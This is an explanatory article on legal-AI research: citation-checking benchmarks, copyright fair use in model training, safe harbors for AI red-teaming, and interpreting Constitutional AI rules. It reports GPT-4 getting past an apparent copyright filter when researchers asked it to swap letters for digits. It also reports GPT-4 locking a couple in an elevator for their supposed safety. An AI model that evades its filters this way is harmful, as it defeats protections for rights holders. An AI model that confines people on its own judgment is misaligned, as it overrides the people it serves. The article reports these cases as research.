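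| All errors | | 84.4% | 62.8% |

Without search tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors. Even with them, only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error. Claude's figure was 76.1%, which gave it the better combined score despite its lower recall. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error. The proportion should be much lower in a typical brief, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

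### Why page references are so hard to check

Page numbers in US case law often come from commercial publishers, and free databases do not always include them. In their blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson reported that GPT-5 scored 82.8% overall but 18.2% on page references. They attributed the lower score to missing information rather than the model's ability.

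The paper's results suggest that the models' ability matters too. About 20% of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so a careful checker could still have found many of the errors. With the same software and databases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found 18.9% of the incorrect page references, while GPT-5 found 52.8%.

Missing records also cause false alarms. The test excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that could not be found in CourtListener. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, partly because it looked for evidence elsewhere more often. People without a subscription to a commercial database have the same trouble telling an obscure case from an invented one.

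Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested a simpler task in which the model is given the full opinion and must decide whether that opinion supports a claim. The best models were right up to 97% of the time on 3,396 claims based on New York decisions, though models still accepted some unsupported claims. This suggests that better access to opinions would help a great deal, but a person would still need to check the results.

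Liu and colleagues want all case law to be free to the public, and they want courts to explain the risk to people without lawyers. They point to Canada, where courts can expect anyone to check whether a case exists because there is a free national database. They acknowledge that their excerpts are much easier to handle than full briefs, the longest of which had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations. But the tools may already be useful for catching ordinary mistakes. They found more than ten errors that lawyers had made before AI drafting was common, including a citation to volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276.

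Henderson and Stammbach have also built a search engine for New Jersey's public defenders, which the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (2026) announced in July. They designed it to return existing briefs, internal documents and public directives in answer to a legal question, so lawyers can work from real documents instead of relying on a chatbot's recall of the law.

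## Copyright, outside testing and written rules for AI models

Much of the text that developers use to train language models is copyrighted, unlike the court opinions and statutes in Pile of Law. US developers have defended training on copyrighted text as fair use, a legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. In *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), Henderson, Li and colleagues warned machine learning researchers that fair use "is not guaranteed".

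### The fair use test

A US court weighs four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it transforms the original into something new
- the nature of the original, since factual work gets less protection than creative work
- how much of the original the user took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the market for the original.

Courts have no fixed formula for weighing the four fair use factors. Henderson and his co-authors concentrated on whether a use transforms the original work, which tends to decide cases. They thought a model that only searches or classifies text would probably qualify as fair use, as Google Books did when it let people search scanned books and see short extracts. A model that writes text can reproduce its sources or compete with them, and a court might then reject the defence.

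The team tested how much copyrighted text popular models would reproduce. Prompts with random excerpts from books rarely produced long copied passages, but famous books led to more copying. Several models reproduced the first page or two of a Harry Potter novel. ChatGPT produced all of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* and about 1,000 words of the first Harry Potter book. GPT-4 stopped almost immediately on Harry Potter, possibly because of a filter, but produced about 7,000 words when the researchers asked it to swap some letters for digits.

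A filter that looks for matching words would also miss some infringement. A court decided that a Star Trek version of the Dr. Seuss book was not fair use, although the two texts scored only 0.04 out of 1 on a measure of overlap. Henderson and colleagues therefore called for filters that compare texts at a higher level than wording. They also wanted training methods, including some based on human feedback, that discourage a model from repeating its sources. In return, lawmakers could limit the liability of developers who use strong measures.

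They worried that authors would lose out if courts allowed everything, and that companies already holding large licensed collections would gain power if courts banned unlicensed training.

### What the courts have decided since

The first US appeals court ruling on AI training, in September 2026, concerned a legal search engine made by Ross Intelligence. Ross had trained it on headnotes, the summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. A trial judge ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, the ABA Journal reported. Ross appealed and called its use "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025).

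The appeals court disagreed. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with Thomson Reuters.

This result fits poorly with the 2023 paper's optimism about search engines, since Ross lost even though its product pointed users to court opinions and did not generate text. The ruling fits better with the paper's warning about products that aim at the same market as the original. It may not apply to chatbots. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the case did not involve generative AI. The court emphasised this, according to Law360's *3rd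 Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately.

Developers have done better in two trial court rulings on generative AI, both from June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the approval to July 2026. The settlement sets no precedent, and because the judge had already found the training fair, it is better understood as payment for the pirated copies.

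In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta on the evidence the authors who sued had presented. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on their own facts. A month earlier, the US Copyright Office had similarly concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not.

In a brief to the New York court hearing the copyright cases against OpenAI, Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, disputed technology companies' argument that training turns copyrighted material into something new. It added that even a transformative use can fail the fair use test, and that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against a developer. It also argued that a market for licensing training data now exists, so unlicensed training costs copyright owners money. Developers can reply that this is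 circular, because owners can charge for training only if the law requires permission.

The two camps also read the Ross decision differently. Madigan argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the court's reasoning threatens chatbot makers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of merger, the doctrine that denies copyright where there are only a few ways to express an idea. A short statement of what a court held is an obvious candidate for merger.

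The 2023 warning has held up well, but the technical measures address only part of the problem. An output filter could not have changed how Anthropic acquired its books and would not have helped Ross, whose product returned court opinions rather than headnotes.

### Protecting outside testers

Testing whether a model copies its sources may violate the developer's terms of use. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated its image generator for "visual plagiarism". Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* and say they also know of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public-interest research. Henderson was one of the paper's 23 authors.

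They proposed that developers make two promises. A legal safe harbor would commit a company not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts, either by letting universities and nonprofits approve access or by giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and avoid harming users or accessing their data.

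Attackers could pose as researchers, and Longpre and his co-authors accept that telling the two apart is difficult. They would make legal protection depend on what a person did, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. This may deter some abuse, but losing protection comes too late if someone has already released dangerous material. Approving researchers in advance would catch more impostors, but it would cause delays and create a new set of gatekeepers.

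A company's promise also cannot prevent a criminal prosecution, and in some places generating certain images is illegal even as a test. The evidence that current terms discourage research is weak. It comes largely from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, which left out people who had been deterred from such research altogether.

After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the new scope ambiguous. Some lawmakers have focused instead on disclosure, which does not stop a company from suspending a researcher's account. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November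 2026).

### Whether terms of use bind anyone

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that courts might not enforce many of these terms, so the legal threat to researchers may be weaker than it looks. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, also co-wrote the fair use paper.

They start from the fact that a copyright licence depends on a valid copyright. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, may be purely functional and therefore outside copyright. Developers generally do not claim to own the outputs, and under current law they probably can't. Developers could rely on contract law instead, but some courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright does not protect. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a user posts a chatbot's answers online,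 a competitor who never accepted the terms can train a model on them.

As of 2024, developers had suspended accounts but had never sued for damages or an injunction to enforce their terms. Henderson and Lemley give the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent. The terms of open image models almost always prohibit these, but the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued over them. The lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence than the legal analysis, because companies may have chosen not to sue to avoid the cost or publicity.

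If Henderson and Lemley are right, a developer's main power over researchers is its control of their accounts, and the technical safe harbor matters more than the legal one. However, a legal threat untested in court can still frighten a researcher who cannot afford a lawyer.

The two authors concede that weak terms also leave developers with fewer ways to stop harmful uses. This matters more because later changes to a model can weaken the safeguards its developer trained into it, as Henderson's group has found. The authors would still rather have legislators define and restrict harmful uses than leave this to companies, whose terms also discourage honest research and competition. However, passing legislation takes much longer than changing a company's terms.

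California's AI Transparency Act relies partly on licence terms, the approach they doubt. Developers' licences must require other companies to preserve the hidden labels that identify AI-generated content, and developers must revoke the licence of any company that removes the labels. The Act also directly orders that company to stop using the system, so enforcement does not have to depend on the licence alone.

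### How a model learns from written rules

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the rules form a "constitution" that guides training:

1. A model that has learned to follow instructions responds to potentially harmful requests.
2. A copy of the model criticises each response using a rule chosen at random, and the original model revises the response. They repeat this several times with different rules.
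3. Developers train a new model on the revised responses, along with some ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes pairs of responses, and a model acting as judge picks the one that better follows a randomly chosen rule. Reinforcement learning then steers the new model towards the kind of response the judge prefers.

The method depends on how models interpret the rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When told of a deadly virus outside, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator for their safety. It later released them on the grounds that keeping them there could do more harm than good.

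If a judge model counts only physical injury as "harm" in one case and includes hurt feelings in the next, the model being trained gets inconsistent feedback. Courts also struggle to interpret statutes consistently, but they can draw on precedent, appeals and established methods of interpretation. Henderson's co-authors on this study included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former justice he had worked with at the California Supreme Court.

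### Measuring disagreement

The team adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each judged whether a chatbot's response in a real conversation complied with a given rule. The researchers drew 5,000 test conversations from WildChat, a public collection. To reduce computation, they ran all 56 rules on 1,000 of these conversations and only selected rules on all 5,000.

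They measured disagreement with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of judges who gave a particular verdict, and the sum runs over the verdicts. If all five judges agree, H = 0. A 4–1 split gives −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50, and a 3–2 split gives about 0.67. With two possible verdicts, the maximum is ln 2, about 0.69, which requires an even split.

For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges disagreed with each other in more than half of the conversations. They disagreed in over 85% of conversations for a rule about recognising a right to equality and for another about desiring only humanity's benefit.

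However, a conversation counted as a disagreement if even one of the five judges dissented. If each judge independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, the five would disagree in about half of conversations. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from model errors rather than ambiguous rules, much as reinforcement learning scores vary between seeds.

Some of it was systematic. The researchers looked at cases where narrow and broad readings of a rule led to opposite verdicts, and checked which reading the judges followed without guidance. All five leaned towards the broad reading overall, but most read certain rules narrowly, including one against offending non-western cultural traditions.

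### Giving the judges a method of interpretation

The team's first remedy was to tell all five judges to interpret a rule in the same way. It wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on legal practice. The narrow strategy resembles textualism, which emphasizes a law's wording, and the broad one resembles purposivism, which emphasizes its aims. The other ten came from more specific principles that courts use to read statutes.

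The researchers tried each strategy on the five rules that had divided the judges most. Judges with no strategy had the highest or nearly the highest average entropy on every rule. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

The researchers also wrongly claim that allowing fewer strategies cannot raise entropy, because there are fewer to choose from. If 12 strategies split 10–2 on a case, the entropy is about 0.45. If the developers then keep both strategies from the minority and only two from the majority, the split becomes 2–2 and the entropy rises to 0.69. Cutting the list to one strategy guarantees agreement only if every judge applies it the same way. The experimental results do not depend on this claim, and elsewhere the researchers say only that such limits should help on average.

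### Rewriting the rules

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules so that different methods of interpretation would lead to the same verdict. This time the team used a single judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, and had it apply each of the 12 strategies. The team chose the five rules on which the strategies disagreed most, which were not the five from the previous experiment.

A smaller model did the rewriting in two ways. In one, it saw three conversations that had divided the interpreters and proposed ten new versions of the rule. The researchers kept the version with the lowest entropy and repeated the process until it stopped helping, for up to ten rounds. In the other, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for lowering entropy and for staying close to the original wording.

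The table shows the best revisions and their average entropy on the 5,000 test conversations. The figures appear to use base-2 logarithms, since the team selected conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, and two verdicts can't reach that with natural logarithms. In base 2, an even split scores 1 and an 11–1 split scores about 0.41.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
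|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and similar rights | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
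| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Three of the revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. A chatbot that provides a soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader could say it broke the original rule, but nobody would say the recipe promotes torture, which the revised rule forbids. The new wording probably produces agreement partly because it demands less. In discussing the torture rule, He and colleagues describe the change as making the rule stricter, which contradicts their own list of original and revised rules.

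Seven people compared the old and new versions, and for each revision in the table, most saw no substantial change in meaning. The team chose these revisions partly because they passed that check. It also tested them with the same judge model that guided the rewriting, so other models might still produce conflicting interpretations of the new wording.

The authors acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule does what its writer intended. They chose the 12 strategies ad hoc, tested only WildChat conversations and did not try the method on large sets of rules with several judges. They also note that people sometimes have good reasons to leave a rule ambiguous, such as letting it adapt to new circumstances. Entropy measures agreement rather than correctness, so five judges who all misread a rule in the same way would still score zero.

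### Using law to guide AI systems

AI developers usually write the rules for their models themselves, with little public scrutiny. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., January 2026), a survey Henderson wrote with 16 others, suggests drawing on law instead, because in a democracy law comes from institutions that the public can hold to account.

They describe three approaches. Developers could design AI systems to comply with existing laws, so that a system marketing a product would avoid fraudulent claims even if fraud law applied only to humans. Developers could also adapt legal methods of interpretation, as the study of the 56 rules did, or borrow legal concepts as models for making AI systems reliable and trustworthy.

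Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" and do not offer it as a complete solution or a substitute for regulating developers. Legal conduct can still do harm. A developer would also have to decide which country's law applies when the company, the servers and the user are in different places, and how to apply concepts such as criminal intent to software. Some of the law is also unsettled. One of the survey's examples is a system that respects copyright law while building a website, but US courts have not settled what copyright law requires of the companies that train such systems.
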